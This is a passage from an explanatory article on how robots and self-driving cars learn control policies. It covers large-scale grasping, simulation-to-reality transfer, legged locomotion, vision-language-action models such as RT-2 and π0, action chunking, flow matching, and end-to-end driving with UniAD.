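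The modular version did so badly mainly because its position estimates were off by about a centimetre, and a better vision system would have narrowed the gap. Some of the samples were small. On the bottle task, 83% and 58% were ten and seven successes out of 12. Joint training does not always help. Hawke and colleagues later found that their car drove much worse when training on driving errors could change its pretrained vision layers. Levine's team had guarded against this by training the control layers first, so that large early errors would not wipe out what the vision layers had learned.

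The policies also performed poorly when the background was very different or clutter was right next to the object. Levine and colleagues suggested training in more varied environments, possibly with several robots at once.

### Seven arms and 580,000 grasps

Google's researchers did this for one skill, picking objects out of a bin. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used seven robot arms, about 1,000 training objects and an ordinary over-the-shoulder colour camera for each arm. The reward was 1 if the gripper held something above a certain height at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step. The system scored each attempt by dropping the object and checking how the camera image changed.

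Like the critic in Wayve's Twizy, QT-Opt's network estimated the future reward Q(s, a), but QT-Opt had no second network to propose actions. Instead, it drew 64 random candidate movements, scored them with Q, and drew another 64 from a bell curve fitted to the best six before choosing one. It repeated this at every step, so it could change the arm's movement halfway through a grasp.

The policy succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects it had never seen, compared with 78% for an earlier Google method trained on 900,000 grasps. It also did things nobody had programmed. It let go of an object that started to slip and took a better hold, pushed apart blocks that lay too close together, knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up, and followed a ball that rolled away. Emptying a bin was harder. Given 30 attempts to pick up 28 objects, the robot failed in three of five trials, because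 the last few objects were often small and stuck in corners.

The training data came from 580,000 grasps, which took about 800 robot hours over four months. During working hours, people changed the objects every four hours. Random movements would almost never have picked anything up, so the arms started with a hand-written routine that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. A final round of 28,000 grasps, made by the policy while it was still learning, raised its success rate from 87% to 96%. All this training produced one skill on one type of arm, and a general-purpose robot would take a very long time to train if every new skill needed this much data.

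### How a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot

Simulated practice is much cheaper than practice on a real robot, but a policy can learn to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap, and they usually address it with domain randomisation. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how this works.

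Engineers first build a simulator and adjust it to measurements of the real machine. For each simulated trial, they then draw a new set of conditions ξ at random: friction, weights, motor strength, delays, lighting, colours. Training maximises the average result,

J(θ) = E_ξ [total reward of the policy π_θ under conditions ξ],

so the policy can't rely on any particular value. It often has a memory, which lets it work out from the last few seconds how slippery or heavy things are this time. Finally, the engineers copy the trained weights to the real robot and run it, usually with no further training.

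In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to appearance. They trained an object detector entirely on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They argued that with enough variety in training, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation". However, a policy trained with randomisation to cope with both ice and sandpaper may be more cautious than either surface requires.

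### OpenAI's cube-solving hand

OpenAI used the method for an extremely difficult task, training a five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube without dropping it (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). An existing program calculated the turns needed to solve the puzzle, so the hand had to learn only the movements.

On an earlier project, the team had spent months choosing the random ranges by hand. This time a program chose them. Each condition began at a single measured value. The program repeatedly set one condition to the edge of its range, tested the policy there, and widened the range if the policy did well, or narrowed the range if it did badly. By the end, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity from about 60% to 140% of normal.

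On the easier test, which needed 15 turns of a face, the real hand succeeded in six of ten trials (60%). On a full scramble needing 26 turns, the most any scramble requires and more than nearly all do, it succeeded in two of ten (20%). In both tests, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When the hand used cameras for this as well, its success rate fell to 20% on the easier test and zero on the full scramble.

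Randomisation greatly improved performance in the real world. Without it, the vision network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. Training with randomisation changed those errors to 7 and 8 degrees. On a simpler task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions, a policy trained with manually chosen randomisation ranges averaged 42.5 successes in a row (out of a possible 50) in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic ranges and the same training time, the average on the real hand was 13.3, and a policy trained for much longer reached 32.

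The policy's memory also seems to have helped. In simulation, the hand flipped the cube over about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice within the same trial, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased the memory.

The cube policy used about 13,000 years of simulated practice, more than 100,000 times as much as the seven arms had collected for QT-Opt. It was less end-to-end than Levine's system because OpenAI trained the vision network separately from the control policy and used motion capture to track the fingertips.

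### Walking at ETH Zurich

Simulation worked best for legs. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Standard equations describe its rigid limbs well, but not its twelve motors, which drive the joints through springs and respond with delays. The team therefore recorded data from the real motors, trained a small network to predict their torque, and built that network into the simulator. The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on one personal computer, and each training session took at most eleven hours. On the real robot, the trained policies broke ANYmal's speed record by 25% and got it back on its feet after falls.

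That was on flat ground in a laboratory. A year later, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, took the robot outdoors without cameras, using only its joint sensors and a motion sensor in its body. Reinforcement learning on rough ground failed when the policy had only these sensors, so the team split the training into two stages. First, a "teacher" policy learned in the simulator with perfect knowledge of the terrain and of every contact. Then a "student" learned to copy the teacher's actions from the recent history of its own sensors, which gives clues about the terrain. For example, a foot that stops earlier than expected has probably hit something. As the policy improved, a program adjusted the terrain to keep it at medium difficulty.

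The controller was trained in simulation only on hard ground, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. When a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it higher, a reflex that nobody had designed. It climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres with a 10-kilogram load, although it had never carried a load in training. In a DARPA competition in underground spaces, two of these robots used the learned controller for four one-hour missions, and it never failed. The hand-designed controller it replaced had often failed on loose branches and mud in the team's forest tests.

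The group added vision in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022). According to *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), the policy also learned how much to rely on vision, since tall grass can register as solid ground. The robot in *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports a single policy that handles stairs, gaps, hurdles and fallen branches, and briefly reaches speeds of up to 6 metres per second.

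### Why walking transferred better than handling objects

Simulators model contact poorly for feet as well as for hands. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) ran the same controllers in two popular simulators; the robot's movements oscillated in one, and its feet drifted across the floor in the other. The controllers still worked on a real robot, probably because a walking robot can make up for a small slip with its next step. A hand that loses its grip often cannot recover it. In *One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026), finger movements that held an object steadily in simulation made real hands lose it permanently, probably because of errors in the contact model.

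Similarly, ANYmal could push through a soft material like mud by treating it as a disturbance, without predicting how it would deform. But a robot that folds a towel has to predict how the towel will deform, because its task is to change the towel's shape.

Objects also vary more than the ground does. *Sumo* (2026) notes that they differ in size, weight, shape and friction, and that rewards for walking have become fairly standard, while handling objects tends to require a new reward for each task. Engineers write a reward, train a policy, test it on the robot and start again. The reward is easy to get wrong. *Physical AI* describes a simulated robot that earns its reward by pushing a part in to the right depth, although the part would not stay there in a real fixture. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) found that few object-handling skills trained this way had moved from simulation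 to real humanoids, partly because simulations often oversimplify contact.

ANYmal crossed rough ground blind, but a robot hand usually needs cameras, touch sensors or both. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes the slow progress with hands to limited touch sensors and inaccurate motor models. In *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025), leaving out visual randomisation made the task easier in simulation but lowered success in reality.

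These obstacles can be overcome. The humanoid hands in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) learned in simulation to handle real objects that were not in their training. *One Demonstration, Many Objects* reports success rates of 76% and 65% on two different robot hands. These results are progress, but they are still far from matching four hours of operation underground without a failure.

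### OpenAI closes its robotics team

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research, and the news came out in July 2021. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba gave lack of data as the main reason. He told an interviewer that the company could make gigantic progress wherever it had data, and that many other fields had plenty (VentureBeat, *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*). He said the team had believed it could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning" (quoted in Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). He still believed in the approach for robotics, but thought some components were missing for artificial general intelligence, the company's main goal. OpenAI also told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people's judgements provide the reward, was bringing faster progress.

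Part of the data problem was that training data was hard to reuse. Kadam and Parsa (2026) note in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that researchers had historically trained a separate policy for each robot, task and environment, so the cube hand's 13,000 years of practice did not help another robot learn to pick up a cup.

### Simulation-trained controllers in humanoids

Training in simulation remains a standard way to teach robots balance and movement. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA scaled it up for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The researchers trained the policy on one task, copying recorded human movement, so they didn't have to write a reward for each skill. They started with 700 hours of motion capture and removed movements the robot couldn't perform, such as sitting down, which left 611 hours. The reward depended mainly on how closely the robot's body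 matched the recording at each moment. Training took a week on 128 graphics processors and produced a network with 42 million weights.

The real robot completed 123 of 124 test movements. Contact was still the weak point. The average position error for the upper body was 22 millimetres in both simulation and reality, but the error for the feet rose from 29 millimetres in simulation to 54 millimetres in reality.

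Such a controller can serve as the lower layer of a larger system. Luo and colleagues connected SONIC to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built from a model pretrained on web images and text. Given a view of the scene, the VLA output short codes for whole-body movements, and SONIC turned them into joint commands. The robot averaged 75% success on five tasks. In the hardest, which it completed in six of ten trials, it walked to a table, picked up a soda can, carried it to a bin, opened the lid by pressing the pedal with one foot while standing on the other, and threw the can in. When the VLA output explicit body poses instead of the codes, the robot never succeeded.

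## 2022 to 2024: vision-language models learn to output movements

### RT-1 and the value of variety

In 2022 robots still learned most skills separately, and Google's robotics researchers tried to teach one network hundreds of tasks at once. Over 17 months, they worked with Everyday Robots, a sister company, to record human demonstrations, mostly in mock-ups of office kitchens. They used 13 mobile robots of the same type, each with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. In *RT-1*, short for Robotics Transformer 1, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe training one policy by behaviour cloning on about 130,000 episodes covering 744 instructions, such as "place water bottle upright".

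RT-1 used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and had only 35 million weights in total. Three times a second, it took in the instruction and the six latest camera images, and output seven numbers for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that chose between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. It had to be small to run at that speed. Gato, an earlier transformer with 1.2 billion weights, needed 1.9 seconds for each action on the robot.

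RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time on more than 200 of its training instructions and 76% of the time on 21 new ones. The new instructions combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways, so they required no new kinds of movement.

The team then retrained the policy on less data. In three versions they limited the number of demonstrations per task. In a fourth they dropped the quarter of tasks that had the fewest demonstrations, which removed only 3% of the recordings. The last column of the table combines tests with new instructions, distracting objects and new backgrounds.

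| Training data in Brohan and colleagues | Share of tasks | Share of demonstrations | Success on training instructions | Success under new conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| At most 200 demonstrations per task | 100% | 51% | 71% | 50% |
| At most 100 per task | 100% | 37% | 55% | 46% |
| At most 50 per task | 100% | 22% | 59% | 29% |
| Fewer tasks | 75% | 97% | 86% | 54% |

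Brohan and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than volume, because removing a quarter of the tasks hurt performance under new conditions almost as much as removing half of the demonstrations. Their detailed results are less clear-cut. On new instructions alone, the version trained on fewer tasks scored 67%, compared with 52% for the version trained on half the data. Removing tasks hurt most when there were distracting objects on the counter, where success fell from 83% to 42%. Each of these figures comes from only 20 to 30 test tasks. A fair reading is that a demonstration of a rare task was worth much more than another demonstration of a common one, but that volume still mattered.

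### RT-2: movements written as text

No team can show a robot how to handle every object and request it might encounter. Vision-language models learn about a wide range of things from web images and text, but they output words. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind showed that such a model can also output movements if engineers write the movements as text. They called the result a vision-language-action model.

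A language model produces text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An RT-2 action consists of eight numbers: a flag that can end the episode, three for how far the gripper should move, three for how far it should rotate, and one for how wide it should open. All but the flag are continuous, so the team cut the range of each into 256 equal bins and replaced the value a with the number of its bin,

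b = ⌊256 × (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the sideways movement could range from −5 to +5 centimetres, for example, each bin would be about 0.4 millimetres wide, and no movement would be bin 128.

The team also trained one version of RT-2 to write a short plan before each action. One training example pairs the instruction "I'm hungry" with a plan to pick up a chocolate bar and the action "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The team adapted two models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, but PaLM-E did not, so the team reused its 256 least-used tokens to represent actions. When RT-2 controlled a robot, software restricted its output to valid action tokens.

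This design needed no new layers, and the model was still trained to predict the next token. Doing this on recorded demonstrations amounts to behaviour cloning. Because a model trained only on robot data can lose what it learned from the web, the team kept web images, captions and questions in the training data. Robot data made up about half of the training examples for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. Compared with training on robot data alone, the mixture raised success under new conditions by about ten percentage points for a model with 55 billion weights, but by only two for one with 5 billion.

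Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1. Its two main versions succeeded in 91% and 93% of trials, and RT-1 in 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, the two versions each averaged 62%, compared with 32% for RT-1. RT-2 also did better on instructions that relied on knowledge from the web, such as "move banana near the sum of two plus one" or "move coke can to person with glasses". The PaLI-X version succeeded in 60% of these trials, the PaLM-E version in 40%, and RT-1 in 17%.

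The largest RT-2 had over 1,500 times as many weights as RT-1, but size alone can't explain the gain. The 5-billion-weight model averaged 9% success under new conditions when trained from scratch on robot data, compared with 42% when it started from web-trained weights. However, PaLM-E's original training had included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though not the movements.

RT-2 was better at interpreting what people wanted, but it had not learned any new movements. It did poorly at picking things up by the handle, wiping with a cloth and folding a towel. It was also slow, with the largest version producing one to three actions per second on a cluster of processors in the cloud.

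### Why an average action can be the worst one

Folding and other fine movements need a policy that can represent several good ways of doing the same thing. Suppose that half of the demonstrators pass an obstacle one metre to the left, which we can write as −1, and half pass one metre to the right, +1. A network that outputs a single number a and trains on squared error minimises

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1.

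The minimum is at a = 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. No demonstrator did that, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not move the minimum.

RT-2's bins partly solve the problem, because the network can give 50% probability each to the bins for left and right. However, a policy that chooses one action at a time can still go left now and right a moment later. Bins are also inefficient for fast, delicate work. A two-armed robot with 14 joint and gripper commands, updated 50 times a second, would need 700 tokens for each second of movement, and the model produces them one after another.

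Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *Diffusion Policy*, using a method from image generators. During training, they take a recorded sequence of actions A, add random noise ε, and train a network to identify the noise from the result and the observation O:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(O, A + ε, k)‖²

The network receives the number k, which indicates how strong the noise is. To control the robot, the policy starts with a sequence of random numbers and repeatedly subtracts some of the predicted noise until a usable movement remains. Different random starts can lead to different movements, so the policy can go left on one attempt and right on another. Because it generates the whole sequence together, its steps all keep to the same side.

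In one simulated test, a robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target and could go round the block either way. Diffusion Policy used both routes about equally often and kept to its choice within each attempt. Two earlier methods favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either. On a real arm, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 20% for the better of two earlier methods. Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 tasks. This figure is relative, so a rise from 71% to 94% counts as a 32% improvement.

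The robot performed only part of each sequence before the policy generated a new one from fresh observations. For most tasks, eight steps worked best. Fewer steps made the robot's movements less consistent, and more made it react too slowly.

### Action chunks

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined more directly the benefit of predicting several actions at once. It introduced ALOHA, which cost less than $20,000 to build and had a pair of robot arms and four webcams. The operator moved two smaller arms by hand, and the larger ones copied their joint angles. The paper also introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a method for training policies that output joint targets in chunks of several actions.

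ALOHA recorded 50 actions per second, so a task of 8 to 14 seconds took 400 to 700 steps. A policy that predicts one action at a time has that many chances to drift from the demonstrations, and the errors compound. If it instead predicts actions in chunks of 100, it makes only four to seven predictions. In simulation, with everything else unchanged, average success rose from 1% without chunks to 44% with chunks of 100. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 or 400, because the robot rarely took in new observations.

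Chunks also help with pauses in the demonstrations. When a demonstrator pauses, the camera images before and after look the same, so a policy that predicts one action at a time may stop and never start again. A chunk that covers the whole pause also includes the movement that follows it.

To handle differences between demonstrations, ACT used a second network during training to compress each recorded chunk into a "style" variable. The policy received this variable along with the camera images, so style could account for some of the differences. In use, the team set the variable to zero, so the robot always worked in the same average style instead of a randomly chosen one.

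With 50 demonstrations of each task (about ten minutes of data), ACT put a battery into a remote control in 96% of 25 attempts and opened a small plastic cup in 84%. A version of RT-1 trained on the same battery demonstrations never succeeded. ACT threaded a cable tie through its loop in only 20% of attempts, even with 100 demonstrations, partly because the black tie was hard to see against the table. Each of these policies was trained only on data from a single task and could do only that task.

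To avoid jerks between chunks, Zhao and colleagues computed a new chunk at every step and took a weighted average of all the predictions for the current moment, a method they called temporal ensembling. The prediction made i steps after the oldest one got the weight exp(−m × i), so a larger m gave older predictions more influence. This worked for ACT, whose predictions were fairly consistent, but averaging is risky if one chunk goes left and the next goes right.

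### Flow matching

In *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the company Physical Intelligence combined a web-trained backbone like RT-2's with action chunks and flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

Each training example starts with a recorded action chunk A and an equally large set of random numbers ε. The computer picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

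At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. In between, it moves along a straight line with constant velocity A − ε. The network receives the blend, τ and the observation o, and learns to predict this velocity v:

L = ‖v_θ(A_τ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

(The paper prints the target as ε − A, which points the wrong way for its own rule for generating movements.)

To generate a chunk, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in ten small steps:

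A_{τ+0.1} = A_τ + 0.1 × v_θ(A_τ, τ, o)

The loss is a squared error, so the network still learns an average. It is an average velocity for a particular blend, however, and that makes the difference. In the example with the obstacle, suppose that the chunk is a single number x, with −1 for left and +1 for right. A perfectly trained network would then predict

v = (m − x) / (1 − τ), with m = tanh(τx / (1 − τ)²).

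Here m is the average of the two possible destinations, weighted by how likely each is given the current x. At the start, x is pure noise and contains no information about the destination, so m is 0. Near the end, a positive x almost certainly belongs to a blend that leads to +1.

If the random starting value is 0.30, the ten steps first take x down to 0.21 at τ = 0.4, because the network still gives similar weight to both sides, which pulls x towards the middle. Then x rises to 0.25 at τ = 0.6, 0.58 at τ = 0.8 and 1.00 at τ = 1, so the robot passes on the right. A starting value of −0.30 produces the mirror image, and the robot passes on the left. A real chunk contains hundreds of numbers instead of one, but the procedure is the same.

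Black and colleagues also chose small values of τ more often than large ones in training. At small values the blend is mostly noise, so the network has to work out a suitable movement almost entirely from the camera images and the instruction, which they thought was the hardest part.

### π0

π0 has two sets of weights within one transformer. The backbone is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model from Google with about 3 billion weights. It processes two or three camera images and the instruction. A smaller set of 300 million weights, the action expert, starts untrained and processes the robot's joint readings and the noisy action chunk. The action expert can use the backbone's internal signals at every layer, but the backbone can't see the actions, so its inputs stay close to those it trained on.

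Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, covering 68 broad tasks on seven types of robot. It added public data, which made up 9.1% of the training mixture. Some tasks had far more data than others, so the team gave each combination of task and robot a weight of n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. A combination with 100 times as much data as another counted only about seven times as much. Each action was a list of 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot, and the team filled the unused places with zeros for smaller robots.

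π0 first learned from the whole mixture, including clumsy demonstrations. It then trained on selected, fluent demonstrations of one task, ranging from five hours for simple tasks to 100 or more for the hardest. Black and colleagues argue that a robot needs both kinds of data. Fluent demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they offer little chance to learn how to recover from one, while a policy trained only on the mixed data works less efficiently.

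On a desktop graphics card, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 50 actions. Encoding three camera images takes 14 milliseconds, processing them together with the instruction and joint readings takes 32, and the ten flow steps take 27. The flow steps are fast because they run only the small action expert and reuse the backbone's stored results, which don't change between steps.

Most of the robots carried out one action every 20 milliseconds ("control at 50 Hz"). A chunk therefore covered one second of movement, and the robot performed the first half of it before π0 produced another. The motors received 50 targets a second, but the policy received new camera images only twice a second. This suits folding a shirt, which doesn't move by itself, but would suit catching a ball much less well.

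After the first stage alone, π0 was nearly perfect at folding a flat T-shirt and at an easier version of clearing a table. After the second stage, it took crumpled laundry out of a bin and folded it, assembled cardboard boxes and packed eggs. It scored more than half of the available points on every task in this harder group. These were among the most advanced results for learned manipulation in 2024, but the scores were averages over ten trials and included credit for partial success. Black and colleagues said that not all the tasks worked reliably.

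The benefit of the first stage depended on the task. When the team taught robots to put a plastic container in a microwave, π0 did much better than ACT and Diffusion Policy after one hour of demonstrations, but about the same after five. On the hardest tasks, π0 usually did much better with the first stage than without it. A version without the web-trained backbone followed instructions less accurately, but it also had only 470 million weights, and the team acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of the backbone from that of model size.

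### Joining one chunk to the next

If a robot like π0's used up its actions before computing more, it would stand still for 73 milliseconds each time. It can avoid the pause by computing the next chunk of actions while it carries out the rest of the current one. At 50 actions per second, the computation takes about as long as four actions, and π0 still has 25 left halfway through a chunk.

However, the new chunk may not fit the old one, because the model generates it from fresh random noise and a camera image that is already four actions old. If the old chunk was moving the arm to the left of an obstacle and the new one moves it to the right, the arm will jerk across or hit the obstacle. Black and colleagues found that ACT's temporal ensembling made π0 perform worse. One likely reason is that averaging a movement to the left with one to the right again sends the arm to the middle.

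In 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a better solution, real-time chunking. The robot will carry out the next four actions of the old chunk while the computer generates a new one, so the method fixes those four actions at the start of the new chunk. It then generates the rest to follow on from them, much as an image editor fills in a missing part of a photograph.

Flow matching makes this possible without retraining. At each of the ten steps, the computer estimates where the chunk is heading,

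Â = A_τ + (1 − τ) × v,

compares the start of this estimate with the old plan, and adjusts the velocity to reduce the difference. The four fixed actions have full weight in the comparison. The other 21 leftover actions have less and less weight the further ahead they lie, so the robot tends to keep to its plan but can change it if the new camera image gives it a reason to. The last 25 actions of the new chunk, which extend beyond the old one, are free. A robot that was passing on the left will therefore normally continue on the left.

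The adjustments take extra computing time, which matters for a method meant to hide delays. A second version needs no adjustments when it controls the robot because, during training, the network receives the first few actions of a chunk without noise and learns to generate the others. *FluentAct* (2026), a later approach to continuing movements while the model computes, cites both versions.

### Do robots learn from other robots' data?

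Few laboratories can collect 10,000 hours of demonstrations. Pooling their data would help if one robot's data were useful for training another. But robots differ in their joints, grippers, cameras and speeds, so a command that lifts a cup with one arm might knock it over with another.

In an early test, Brohan and colleagues added to RT-1's training data 209,000 successful grasps from Google's earlier QT-Opt project, which had used a different type of arm. The robot's success rate at picking objects from a bin rose from 22% to 39%, while its performance on kitchen tasks fell by only two points. When they trained the policy on the other arm's data alone, it never succeeded. The policy could apparently use that data only once it had learned from its own robot's data how that robot's commands worked.

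Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration led by Google DeepMind, extended the idea to many laboratories in 2023. Kadam and Parsa report that its collection contains more than a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot and 21 institutions. According to *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), it combined 60 existing datasets. The collaboration retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on part of this data. In laboratories with little data of their own, the retrained RT-1 succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their robots. Retraining did not help RT-1 in laboratories that already had plenty of data, apparently because its network was too small to learn from the full mix of data.

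The retrained RT-2 was about three times as successful as the original on skills that appeared in another robot's data but not in its own robot's data. Much of this gain disappeared when the team left out the dataset containing those skills. These results are better evidence of transfer than the comparison with the laboratories' own methods, because those methods also differed from RT-1 in design.

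OpenVLA (2024) made this type of model publicly available. It has 7 billion weights, was trained on 970,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, and writes its actions as bins, as RT-2 does. Its developers reported a success rate across 29 tasks that was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of the retrained RT-2, which was nearly eight times as large. This showed that a smaller open model could compete, but because the two models had different backbones and training data, it did not show how much any robot had learned from the other robots' data.

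Black and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained OpenVLA on π0's data. It did badly when trained on data from all the robots, and better when trained only on data from the arm used in the test. They blamed OpenVLA's design, because it predicted one action at a time and could not handle fast control. OpenVLA also had fewer training steps than the full π0, but a version of π0 with no more steps than OpenVLA still did better. Pooling data from different robots therefore does not always help, and how much a model can learn from it depends partly on how the model produces actions. Even for π0, they said that it "remains to be seen" how much training on some tasks and robots improved performance on others.

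### What later models changed

Developers soon improved OpenVLA with a revised training recipe, OpenVLA-OFT, which made it predict chunks of continuous actions and produce all the numbers at once. According to Kadam and Parsa, this raised its average score on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from 76.5% to 97.1% and made it 26 times as fast. Later tests found that models with such scores can fail when the scene changes slightly.

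OpenVLA-OFT outputs a single best guess. Kadam and Parsa consider this kind of output well suited to narrow training on particular tasks, although it should be a serious weakness according to the argument about the obstacle. The likely reason is that averaging does harm only when demonstrators disagree, and they may all do much the same thing on one narrow task.

Tokens also became useful again. At 50 actions a second, each value is nearly the same as the one before, so writing every value as a separate token is wasteful. FAST, a method that Physical Intelligence and academic colleagues introduced in 2025, compresses the chunk first. For each joint, it replaces the H values a₀, a₁, … with the strengths of H waves,

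c_k = Σₙ aₙ cos(π(n + ½)k / H),

where the sum runs over all the values in the chunk. This is the discrete cosine transform, which the JPEG format also uses for photographs. The number c₀ reflects the average position, c₁ a slow sweep from one side to the other, and larger k faster and faster wiggles. A smooth arm movement contains hardly any fast wiggles, so most of these numbers round to zero, and the rest fit into far fewer tokens. Kadam and Parsa report that FAST allowed models that output tokens to match diffusion-based ones after up to five times less training time.

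A model still has to produce FAST tokens one after another, which takes longer than ten flow steps, but the tokens have another use. In π0, the action expert starts with random weights, and its early errors pass back into the backbone and can damage what the backbone learned from the web. Levine and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem in 2015.

The newer remedy is called knowledge insulation. The backbone learns from recorded actions by predicting them as FAST tokens, which is close to its original task of predicting text. The action expert learns from the same actions by flow matching. It can read all of the backbone's internal signals, but its errors do not adjust the backbone during training, as they would in strict end-to-end learning. When the robot is working, only the action expert needs to generate the movement, so control stays fast.

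Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) use this combination in *π0.7*, a successor of π0 with a backbone of 4 billion weights and an action expert of 860 million. They encountered the averaging problem again on a larger scale. Their training data includes failures and slow attempts as well as good demonstrations, and they warn that a model trained on it without further information would blend the different strategies into mediocre ones. They therefore label episodes with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they can then ask the model for a fast, high-quality attempt with no mistakes.

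## 2023 to 2026: end-to-end driving on public roads

In 2019 most self-driving companies still connected separate programs through hand-written interfaces. By the end of 2025 Tesla, Wayve and Waymo were all training their driving systems end to end. They disagreed mainly about what a car needs besides the network, such as laser scanners, detailed maps and a separate check on the network's decisions. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the shift to end-to-end training mostly to scale, because fleets of customers' cars can now record millions of hours of driving. By comparison, Wayve's first city network learned from about 30 hours.

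### UniAD: separate modules, one goal

In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), Hu, Yang and colleagues kept the modules of a conventional driving system but trained them together. The paper, which introduced the UniAD model, won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point.

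UniAD first turns images from cameras around the car into features arranged as a view from above. One module detects and tracks other road users, and another maps lanes and crossings. A third forecasts where each road user will go, and a fourth predicts which patches of ground will be occupied. A planner then outputs the car's path for the next three seconds.

The modules communicate through queries. Each query is a list of learned numbers that represents one thing, such as a car or a lane. It can carry any information that proved useful in training, whereas a hand-written interface might give the planner a box with a position and a speed. Queries also allow training to use errors in the planned path to adjust the modules that process the images. Hu and colleagues trained the perception modules alone for six passes through the data and then the whole system for 20, because this was more stable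 than training everything from the start.

Tests on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, also measured how much each module helped the planner. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

| Trained with the planner in Hu and colleagues | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
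| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion forecasts | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| The same, plus occupied ground | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
| All of these, but as separate outputs from shared features | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

The last row shows that training on all the tasks without connecting the modules gave worse results than training the planner alone, so the benefit came from the connections.

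Even UniAD kept a hand-written step at the end. Before the car would follow the network's path τ̂, an optimiser looks for a nearby path τ that minimises

f(τ) = λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ Σ D(τ_t, O_t),

where O_t is the ground predicted to be occupied at time t, and D grows as the path gets closer to it. The first term keeps the car near the network's path and the second pushes it away from obstacles. At three seconds ahead, this step cut the collision rate from 1.39% to 1.05% and moved the path slightly further from the human's.

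*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that all these tests were open-loop. nuScenes also turned out to be a weak test of driving. On one common version of the distance measure, UniAD's error is 0.66 metres, while a small network that receives only the car's own motion, and no images, has an error of 0.35 metres.

Both figures appear in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026), which also tested UniAD in closed loop. The simulator, HUGSIM, renders realistic camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds cars that stand still, approach, cross or steer at the test vehicle. Look kept UniAD's perception and forecasts and replaced its planner with each of sixteen combinations of textbook methods. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average for safety and comfort.

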